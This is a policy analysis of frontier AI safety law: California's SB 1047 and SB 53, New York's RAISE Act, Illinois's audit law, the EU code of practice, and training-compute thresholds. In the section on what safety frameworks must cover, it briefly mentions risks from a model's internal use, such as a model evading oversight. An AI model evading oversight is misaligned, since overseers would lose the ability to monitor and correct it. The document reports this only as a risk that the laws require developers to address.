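The frontier safety template began as company practice. In 2023 Anthropic published an early safety framework, its "responsible scaling policy", and OpenAI published another, its "preparedness framework". *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) reports that practices still varied from company to company two years later. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 called for a larger group of companies to do what a few had already started doing.

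By then California's legislature was considering a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced in February 2024. It was the first American bill to focus on extreme risks from frontier models. It contained the template but went well beyond it. The bill would have made developers liable if their models caused or materially enabled critical harms, and required them to build in a way to shut a model down completely. It would also have required cloud computing companies to monitor customers who were developing AI. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

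Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, also applies only to models trained with very large amounts of computation, so this objection doesn't explain why he signed it. A more likely reason is that SB 53 left out SB 1047's liability rule, shutdown requirement and duties on cloud companies.

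The same month, Newsom asked three scholars to lead a study of how California should govern AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published that June, took no position on any bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information about their safety practices and outsiders can check it. It favored whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and a system for reporting harms after a model's release. It also warned that early choices about governance can create lasting path dependence. Before any state had enacted a frontier AI law, the report urged states to work toward harmonizing their rules to reduce the burden on developers.

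Less than a month later, Wiener proposed amending an existing bill, SB 53, to require safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting. In July, legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator, but they removed it before Newsom signed the bill in September.

### One circle of experts

CSIS doubts that the Brussels effect explains why European and American rules look alike. It argues that the texts went through a "coevolution" between the fall of 2023 and 2025, with many of the same people working on them in parallel. It cites Yoshua Bengio and Rishi Bommasani as examples. Bengio publicly supported SB 1047 and, shortly after its veto, began chairing the working group on technical risk mitigation for the EU code. Bommasani was vice chair of the code's transparency group and a lead writer of the California report.

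State legislators also coordinated their bills, and many of the same civil society groups took part in Europe and the United States, some with money from the same funders. A few companies commented on all the texts. CSIS adds that President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, gave European negotiators and state legislators an early reference point, including a training compute threshold.

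The overlap among contributors was somewhat wider than these examples suggest. Bengio also reviewed a draft of the California report, as did Markus Anderljung, who helped write the 2022 forecast of a Brussels effect. Scott Singer was a lead writer of the report and coauthored the survey of state bills published the following month.

People who worked on both texts could have carried ideas in either direction, including from Europe to California. The timing is better evidence against simple copying, since Wiener proposed his amendments in the same week that the Commission published its code, although earlier drafts of the code had been public for months. California also left out distinctive parts of the code, such as the risk of large-scale manipulation, which a legislature copying it might have included. CSIS has a reason to play down European influence, because it wants a US administration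 that dislikes regulation to build on the state laws. Its argument is also compatible with the *de facto* effect, since companies may use the work they do for Europe everywhere, regardless of how American legislators got their ideas.

Coevolution partly overlaps with diffusion. Simmons and colleagues describe networks of experts, or epistemic communities, as a channel for both learning and emulation. If such a network spread the template, legislators may keep it as long as the experts recommend it. A change in expert opinion could then lead several jurisdictions to change their rules at around the same time, even if none cared about matching the others.

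### New York rewrites its bill

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. Governor Hochul had until the end of the year to negotiate changes, and Phillips-Robins and Singer pointed out in July that events in California could still influence her decision.

According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*, New York Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a text nearly identical to California's SB 53 and treated it as her best offer. Legislators wouldn't accept such a large change, and the two sides seemed to have reached a stalemate before they compromised. A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments, the following year. Hochul signed the original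 bill on these terms in December 2025 and the amendments on March 27, 2026.

| Provision | New York's bill, June 2025 | California's SB 53 | New York's law as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the fullest duties | Over $5 million in compute on one model and $100 million in total | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Same as California |
| Bar on deploying models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | No |
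| Smallest number of deaths or serious injuries covered | 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Transparency report with each new model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ownership statement and fees | No | No | Yes |

The choice between compute cost and revenue affects which companies the law covers. Some developers raise large sums from investors but earn little, and Route Fifty notes that Chinese AI companies also generally have lower revenue. Under the amended law, a company with low revenue doesn't have to publish a safety framework, however much it spends on training. The amendments also removed a provision that covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

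It's less clear whether the rewrite removed an audit requirement and whistleblower protections from New York's bill. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* lists both among the provisions removed. Phillips-Robins and Singer, writing a month after the bill passed, found neither in it. CSIS reports that both appeared in an initial version, so legislators may have removed them before Hochul became involved.

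New York also adopted some duties from the California text that its own bill had lacked. Besides the transparency reports, large frontier developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models.

Legislators won other changes in the negotiations. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred, while Hochul's proposal would have allowed 15 days from when the developer was certain. A framework must explain in detail how the developer will "handle" risks, a stronger word than California's "approach". New York's new supervisory office can write its own rules, unlike its Californian counterpart.

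Under the ownership rules described in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, a large frontier developer must file a statement naming certain owners before it develops or deploys a frontier model in New York. If the company is privately held, these include any owner with a stake of 5 percent or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the new office's costs. Failure to file can bring a penalty of $1,000 a day. Bores said the deal had proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

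### Lock-in or a preference for lighter rules

New York is the main example behind CSIS's suggestion of a "lock-in effect", since the Massachusetts bill had not passed by June 2026. In several respects, though, the New York rewrite doesn't look like an attempt to reduce the burden of mismatched rules, which would have meant dropping the provisions that make developers do separate work and keeping the rest. New York cut its maximum fines by nine-tenths, although a higher fine doesn't require a second framework or a different test. It also kept or added the 72-hour deadline, the ownership statement and the fee, which all impose work or expense that California doesn't.

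Two of the changes fit lock-in better. With a shared revenue threshold, a company that knows its status in California also knows it in New York. The bar on risky deployments could have created a serious mismatch between the states, because a developer might have had to withhold a model from New York while selling it in California. But the bar would have required little more of a company that kept its Seoul promise.

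Industry pressure explains more of what disappeared. CSIS itself thinks legislators probably gave up deployment bans because of industry opposition and concern that such rules were too prescriptive. Companies had also fought SB 1047 in 2024, when no state had a frontier AI law for it to conflict with. That suggests they disliked the strict duties themselves and would have objected even if every state had adopted the same ones. Route Fifty reports that developers had also secured significant changes to SB 53, so when Hochul copied it, she adopted a text that industry had already helped soften.

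Hochul may also have wanted a lighter law for her own reasons. Davis Wright Tremaine quotes her December memorandum, which objected that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". She could have made this complaint even if California had never passed a law. The memorandum isn't conclusive evidence of her motives, because a governor under pressure from companies might well offer a technical objection, and she may also have valued a match with California. Her own preference and the companies' pressure are hard to separate, since both would have led to the same deletions.

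Hochul's preferences and industry pressure don't explain why she used California's wording, when she could have made the bill less strict by deleting a few sections. SB 53 was a finished text that California's legislature had passed and its governor had signed after vetoing a stricter bill. That made it an obvious text to agree on, and developers could reuse the frameworks they were already writing for California. The benefits of matching California may therefore have shaped the wording of New York's law, while Hochul's preferences and industry pressure determined how strict it was.

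This is a weaker effect than lock-in, because neither side in New York wanted an incompatible rule. The legislature's bill required a published safety protocol and incident reports, so developers could have reused much of their work for California even if Hochul had signed it unchanged.

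## The duty to publish a safety framework

California's law requires a large frontier developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework. New York borrowed this wording, and the Illinois law uses the same four verbs. Because the developer must implement and comply with its framework, whatever it chooses to put there becomes a legal duty. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly committee that worked on SB 53, said in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and then have to follow them.

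### What goes into the document

Five of the ten topics that the California Legislature listed concern the dangers of a model. The developer describes how it sets and tests thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which mitigations it applies after testing, and how it reviews the test results and mitigations before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It also describes how it uses outsiders to check its work and how it handles risks from internal use, such as a model evading oversight. The other five topics concern the organization: the standards it follows, how it protects unreleased model weights (a model's learned numbers), how it responds to incidents, how it governs itself internally, and how it updates the framework.

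Because each developer sets its own standard on each topic, two companies could adopt very different limits on help with chemical weapons and both comply.

New York's legislators first proposed stricter requirements. As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required "reasonable" protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm" if they worked. A court could have held a company's protections against that standard. The bill also required a company's protocol to be detailed enough for an outsider to tell readily whether the company had followed it. The version the Senate passed in June kept the reasonableness standard but dropped the clause about detail. The final law has neither provision, although it does require developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic.

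The final text is broader than the bill in one respect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York dropped language under which a harm counted only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and those activities were a "substantial factor" in it. A New York framework must now cover any foreseeable catastrophe to which the model would materially contribute, as in California.

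Signatories of the EU code commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, according to the Future of Life Institute. That is an outside standard, so a company with a thin framework could satisfy California and still fall short in Europe. The G7 scheme uses a questionnaire instead. Every participant answers the same questions, so the answers are easier to compare than frameworks that each company organizes in its own way. But describing a current practice doesn't commit a company to continuing it.

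### Who reads it

In Europe the regulator reads the whole framework, and the public may get only a summary or nothing. In the American states, anyone can read the framework on the developer's website, but the developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

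SB 53 doesn't require the developer to send the unredacted framework to anyone. New York's original bill would have let the attorney general see the unredacted protocol on request, and the June version allowed only redactions that federal law required. The enacted law contains no such right. According to the New York State Senate's final text, it does let the new office in the Department of Financial Services require developers, by rule, to send in their frameworks. In Illinois, an outside auditor will see the unredacted version.

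| Regime | Who receives the unredacted framework | Review | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Nobody by right; companies should share withheld details with trusted bodies | No fixed interval | None |
| G7 reporting framework | No framework required | None required of a framework | None |
| EU code | AI Office | At least every 12 months once a model is on the market | No separate penalty; the Commission enforces the Act's own duties |
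| California | Nobody automatically | Yearly | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | Nobody automatically; the office may require filing | Yearly | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | Independent auditor | Yearly | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

### Rewriting a promise and breaking one

The three state laws let a developer change its safety framework, and even weaken it, without official approval. The developer has 30 days to publish the new version and can work under it during that time, before the public learns of the change.

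The first serious test of these provisions came in February 2026, less than two months after California's SB 53 took effect, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The law did not prevent this, because the attorney general can enforce a pause commitment only while it is in the company's framework. If the commitment is in a separate voluntary policy, the penalty for violating the framework may never apply to it.

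The decision is harder to reconcile with the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks are too high, though nobody can enforce that promise. Rewriting the framework would change less in Europe, because the AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risk applies regardless of what the framework contains.

Breaking a promise that is still in the framework is riskier for a company than deleting the promise. Suppose a framework says that outside biologists will test every new model before release, and the company releases one without the test. The company has then violated SB 53, whereas under the Seoul commitments it would face embarrassment. SB 53 also requires it to publish a transparency report with the model that summarizes how far outside evaluators took part. An accurate report would be evidence of the violation. If the report instead claims that the biologists tested the model, the company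 has probably committed a second violation, because the law also forbids materially misleading statements about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

Many breaches would leave no such trace in public documents, so the state may depend on employees to report them. California and Illinois protect staff who work on catastrophic risk if they report a violation. Both California's SB 53 and the Illinois law require an anonymous internal reporting channel, monthly updates to the employee who used it and quarterly summaries for directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes these requirements as going beyond California's. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, so its attorney general relies more on what companies publish.

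The fines are small for companies of this size, since $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of any large frontier developer's yearly revenue. New York's original bill would have fined a developer up to 5 percent of the total compute cost of its frontier models for a first violation and up to 15 percent for later ones. A company that had spent $100 million on compute could have been fined up to $5 million for the first violation and $15 million for each later one. The bill would also have let the attorney general ask a court to order the company to comply, while the enacted New York law provides only for fines.

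### One document for several governments

The state laws' equivalence clauses cover only federal rules, so no state accepts a framework written for another state or the EU in place of its own. Developers can still reuse their work because the state laws are similar. The statutes also let a company include its transparency report in a larger document, such as the system card that developers commonly publish with a new model, so it doesn't have to write a separate report for each state.

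The main parts of the European framework overlap with those of the American ones. Risk tiers in the EU code correspond to capability thresholds in the state laws, the safeguards for each tier correspond to mitigations, and both cover who in the company is responsible. A developer could write the fullest version for the AI Office, including the forecast of when its models will pass the current highest tier and the sections on manipulation, then publish a redacted version for the states. CSET suggested in July 2025 that the code might shape global expectations as a minimum standard of practice. If so, the code could enter American frameworks directly, because one of the ten topics is how the developer incorporates international standards.

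Much of the material for these frameworks existed before any of the duties applied. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety measures in the code's third draft with what leading AI companies had already committed to or were doing voluntarily. The comparison was possible only because European drafters and companies were working with similar concepts. It can't establish that any company meets the code, because the final text replaced the draft the day before the comparison came out, and a public commitment is weak evidence of what a company does in practice.

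A new law requiring a safety framework adds less work for developers if it copies an existing one. Suppose a framework takes 100 days of staff time to write and 5 days to adapt for another government that asks for the same contents. Once California has its law, a state that copies it adds 5 days to a developer's work, while a state that demands a different document adds 100. Companies therefore have less reason to oppose a copied law, and legislators can reuse a tested text. If California had no law, the new state's framework would take 100 days whatever contents the state chose.

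In this example, departing from the template adds 95 days of staff time, whether one other government uses it or ten do. The lock-in is weaker than in the earlier five-jurisdiction example, where each additional member made leaving harder. For paperwork, most of the benefit of coordination may come with the first partner. The extra 95 days are unlikely to deter a government that seriously wants another design.

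The shared design of the rules means a company could use a single framework everywhere, but the penalties for breaking it also give companies a reason to keep separate documents. A promise written to reassure the AI Office becomes enforceable in three American states if it appears in the framework published there. A cautious lawyer might advise giving the AI Office the detail and keeping the American version short.

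### Whether publication makes anyone safer

A company could publish a framework with high thresholds and weak mitigations, follow it exactly, and release a dangerous model without breaking any of the three state laws. The California and New York legislatures more or less acknowledged this. Both wrote into their statutes that they intended to create more transparency and that safety would depend in part on developers taking due care, though neither law imposes a general duty to take that care.

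The usual reply is that the law makes companies' promises binding. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* stressed that SB 53 would require developers to follow their published policies, whereas some companies seemed to ignore their voluntary commitments. Publication also lets outsiders compare companies and notice when one weakens its framework. For example, critics could object when Anthropic dropped its pause commitments because those commitments had been public.

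Enforcing safety frameworks may lead developers to promise less, particularly now that they have seen which sentences a prosecutor could use. A company can be fined for skipping outside testing if it promised to test before every release, but not if it promised only to "consider" testing. New York's abandoned clause on detail would have helped by making a vague protocol unlawful in itself. Its replacement, an instruction to describe things in detail, may have some of the same effect if the state's new office insists on it, but California has no equivalent.

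The freedom to decide what a framework contains weakens the duty to publish one, but also makes the duty easier to accept. A government or company that changes its mind about acceptable risk can keep the requirement and change the framework's contents. If the requirement survives for decades, that may be because it rarely stops anyone from doing what they want, and its survival would then be poor evidence of lock-in.

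### How audits came back

Audits address the narrower problem that companies currently report on their own compliance. In July 2025, Bauer-Kahan's California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a requirement for yearly audits of whether developers complied with their own protocols, following the expert report that Governor Newsom had commissioned. The committee explained in its analysis that the duty would start only in 2030, so that the "nascent industry of AI auditors" had time to grow. The requirement had been removed by September, and the committee listed the removal among several changes made to address opponents' concerns.

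The March 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act required a yearly independent audit and protected whistleblowers, but the version that passed in June did neither. Both provisions were therefore gone before Governor Hochul's amendments, though some summaries imply that her amendments removed them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* is more accurate in contrasting the final law with "earlier drafts and the initial proposal". The statute has no audit duty and takes effect on January 1, 2027, but JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists audits among the Act's duties and gives July 2027 as its starting date.

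Illinois's bill had been idle for more than a year, but it moved quickly after Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first of four amendments on May 11, 2026. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Senate passed the amended bill 52–5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110–0 on May 27. Members of both parties sponsored it.

The Illinois audit clause closely resembles the one New York had dropped. Both give a newly covered developer 90 days before the duty applies and call for a detailed assessment of internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". Both also require the lead auditor's signature and make the developer keep the report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. The Illinois drafters, who added the clause to California's ten topics, may have copied New York's abandoned bill or drawn on an earlier source common to both.

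Beginning in 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly added safeguards that New York's clause had lacked: the auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted material, but the developer may require that this happen on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied and describes any material deviations, as well as its own methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Even a report handed over on request may contain redactions, whereas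 New York's original clause would have let the attorney general see the full report on request.

Illinois SB 315 calls for an audit of compliance with its own section on frameworks and transparency, so an auditor need not test a model. If a company sets a reckless threshold and stays within it, the auditor should report that it complied. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* made the audits sound more ambitious by describing them as independent inspections of AI systems. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) more accurately describes a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. It compares the audits with those required by the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

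The audit should still make the framework easier to enforce. A company can already be punished for breaking its framework, and the attorney general can use a report of a material deviation to decide where to look. The audit may also discourage the vaguest promises, because an auditor who can't tell what a framework requires will have trouble certifying that the company complied.

Illinois's law is good evidence that a state can add to the template without disturbing the rest. But states don't always keep proposed additions. In 2025, legislators in both California and New York proposed an audit requirement and then removed it. No state had a frontier AI law in force at the time, so they can't have removed it to match another state's law. Illinois later adopted an audit requirement even though it created a mismatch with both states, and only five legislators voted against the bill. The mismatch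 seems to have had little influence on whether a state required audits, which fits the theory that adding to the template causes little difficulty. The Illinois case doesn't show how the state would have fared with a wholly different kind of document.

Bills in Massachusetts and Michigan also propose audits. If either state passes an audit requirement that matches the Illinois clause, developers could probably reuse much of their Illinois audit there, since the auditor would be checking the same framework. Other states would then have a reason to copy the Illinois clause, which is currently unusual.

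## Training-compute thresholds

Whether a developer must have a safety framework depends first on how much computation it used to train its model. The EU's strictest duties begin at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), and the three American state laws begin at 10²⁶, ten times as many. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives two reasons for using this measure. Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, and a developer can estimate the amount before training starts, when there is no model to test.

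### Estimating the number

A language model trains on text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training process then adjusts its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. For every token, each parameter accounts for about two operations in the prediction and four in the adjustment. Total training compute is therefore roughly

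*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) offer this formula for large dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

For a dense model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU presumes that this model poses systemic risk, while California, New York and Illinois don't cover it, however rich its developer is. A model of the same size would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach the three states' threshold.

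The developer can check the result against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. With 20,000 chips that each peak at 989 trillion operations per second and run at half speed, the example training run would take about 42 days. The European Commission accepts either method if the developer believes its estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. With that margin, the true figure for the example could be anywhere from 2.5 to 4.7 × 10²⁵, still between the two thresholds. But a developer that estimates 9 × 10²⁴ might have crossed the EU's threshold without knowing it.

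A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the line, which can be before training begins.

### A temporary number that spread

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced 10²⁶ operations into American policy as a temporary threshold. Developers had to report any model trained with more than that amount of compute to the government until the Secretary of Commerce defined which models the duty covered. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) found no known model above the threshold at the end of 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislators had already borrowed the figure.

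The May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and also, as Pistillo and Villalobos recount, any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. As training methods improved, smaller models would have come under the law without a new vote. The final bill kept only the fixed number, limited it to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and let a state agency change the threshold from 2027.

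SB 53 kept the number but removed the agency's power to change it. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version would have let the attorney general adjust some definitions, but legislators removed this provision to satisfy opponents. To satisfy them, legislators also excluded models below the compute threshold and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after, but only the legislature can make them.

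Before New York adopted California's definition, its law covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in compute, and models distilled from them for more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Illinois uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California, and federal drafts in 2026 have also used 10²⁶ operations.

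| Rule | Compute line | Financial test | Treatment of fine-tuning | Who can move the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | None | Unclear | Secretary of Commerce |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ | Training cost over $100 million | A large enough fine-tune, from 3 × 10²⁵, is itself covered | State agency, from 2027 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million for the fullest duties | Counts toward the total | Legislature |
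| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | Counts toward the total | Commission |

The state laws apply their revenue test separately from their compute threshold. California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports, but not a safety framework, from a company with $400 million in revenue and a model above 10²⁶. A company with $10 billion in revenue and the 3.6 × 10²⁵ model from the example has no obligations under that law. Europe would treat both companies as providers of models with systemic risk if they sold there, though its code allows simpler compliance for small firms. In New York, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, a company that only hosts or builds on other developers' models isn't a frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

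### The European presumption

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A provider can try to rebut this presumption when it notifies the Commission, for instance with evidence that its model is well behind the most advanced ones.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that this power could apply to ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission would first have to accept that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, since its guidelines normally reserve that term for models that can generate language, images or video. California's SB 53 gives no state agency a comparable power,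 so a small model unusually good at designing viruses would stay outside the law until the legislature amended it.

The European total also includes some computation done before training, such as generating synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 synthetic examples with another model and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation behind all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any "parent" model whose outputs it uses for distillation. California's total includes fine-tuning, as PolicyRisk notes, and also reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model, but the statute doesn't mention synthetic data. A developer may therefore have to calculate two totals for one model.

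The EU has a separate rule for companies that modify someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the model in the example, that threshold would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than an ordinary business uses to adapt a model.

### How many models will cross the lines

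A fixed training-compute threshold covers more models each year as developers buy more and faster chips. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models will exceed different thresholds by the end of 2028.

They started with the world's total computation for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate averages a forecast of 3.4-fold, based on chip production and use, and the 6.3-fold yearly growth in training compute between 2017 and 2023. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, a choice they describe as subjective. They then assumed that 40 percent of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

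To divide this computation among models of different sizes, they used the pattern in Epoch AI's database of notable models from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest one accounted for about 90 percent of training compute. Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share the largest model will take. At most two developers can train a model of that size if it takes half of a year's training compute, and at most 20 can if it takes 5 percent.

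| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10²⁵. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold in the coming months. Both figures fit the direction of the forecast, but neither shows whether its numbers for 2028 are right.

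The forecast covers a different set of models from the one regulators will supervise. It includes Chinese models that nobody sells in Europe or the United States, and it leaves out companies that take on duties by modifying a model. Epoch's database also omits less prominent models, which probably makes the medians too low. One company can have many models above a threshold, so 165 models would mean far fewer than 165 safety frameworks.

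Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold, which would cover each model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. A regulator could plan its staffing around that number, but a developer might not know whether its next model would be covered until it learned what its competitors had trained.

### Why compute is becoming a worse guide

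*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute as a first filter. Regulators would use it to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then test those models before deciding what safeguards they need. Heim and Koessler also expected regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures. A first filter can flag some harmless models, as long as it seldom misses a dangerous one.

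Distillation makes such misses more likely. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distilling a large model can cut the compute needed for a similarly able one by up to about tenfold. SB 53 still covers a developer that distills its own large model, because training that model already made it a frontier developer. But a rival that trains on the large model's outputs might match most of its abilities at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and have no obligations under SB 53.

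Reinforcement learning poses a different problem, because a given amount of compute spent on it may improve a particular skill much more than the same amount spent on ordinary training on text. In this stage, a model attempts tasks such as writing working code, and training strengthens whatever led to success. California and the EU both count the compute it uses. Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on this later stage, and that compute is a poor predictor of performance on individual tasks. Two models with the same total compute could therefore differ greatly in their ability to break into a computer network.

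No threshold counts the computation that a model uses after release. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer can usually replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that would need 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once, but only 10²⁴ in one that uses more computation per answer, which would put the second model below both thresholds. Using hundreds of times more computation per answer would be impractical for a free chatbot with millions of users, but feasible for an attacker who needs only a few good answers.

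The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) objects that lawmakers abandoned the AI Act's technologically neutral approach by relying on a single number. Erben and colleagues still consider compute the best measure available before a model's release, because the alternatives are harder to estimate in advance or to verify.

Even supporters of compute thresholds can disagree about whether to raise or lower them. Models of a given ability need less compute as training becomes more efficient, so a regulator has to lower the threshold to keep covering them. But the leading models are trained with increasing amounts of compute, so a regulator that wants to cover only those models has to raise it. A fixed threshold can cover last year's unremarkable models and still miss a small, dangerous one.

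### Why Europe has not moved its line

The EU's threshold is a good test of inertia because powerful governments have asked for a change that the Commission can make without new legislation. Under Article 51 of the AI Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". It would do so by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

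In a document dated January 20, 2025, the French government asked for the EU's systemic-risk threshold to be updated by August 2, when the duties for model providers began, according to Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*. France had a national interest in the threshold because a model from Mistral, its leading AI company, was among those above it. By July, France and Germany were both pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*.

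In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter said they had written it for only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, many well behind the frontier. They suggested that the Commission could raise the threshold, make the presumption easier to rebut, add measures of capability, or announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

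The study by Erben and colleagues, published in October 2025, recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year. It was an outside study, so its recommendation didn't bind the Commission. In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but by April 9 the Commission hadn't committed to an update. Its enforcement powers took effect on August 2, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), and in September Ansari still listed 10²⁵ as the threshold in force.

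Legal certainty may explain part of the delay. Developers plan large training runs months ahead, and the Commission had only just published detailed guidance on the existing threshold. But a higher threshold would remove duties, so few companies would have reason to object to a sudden change. Legal certainty matters more if the Commission expects to reverse the change later. A company released from its duties by a threshold of 10²⁶ might dismiss its safety staff, then need them again if better training methods led the Commission to lower the threshold.

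Limited staff is a more convincing reason, at least for a delay of a year or so. The code's drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, which suggests they thought it was understaffed. The internal note from February listed the procedures for enforcing the rules on AI models as the top priority, and the Commission went ahead with that work. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes draft rules on how the Commission will evaluate models and impose fines. The Commission needed those rules before August, while the old threshold would keep working for the time being. Once dozens more providers start submitting frameworks and reports, the same staff shortage becomes an argument for raising the threshold.

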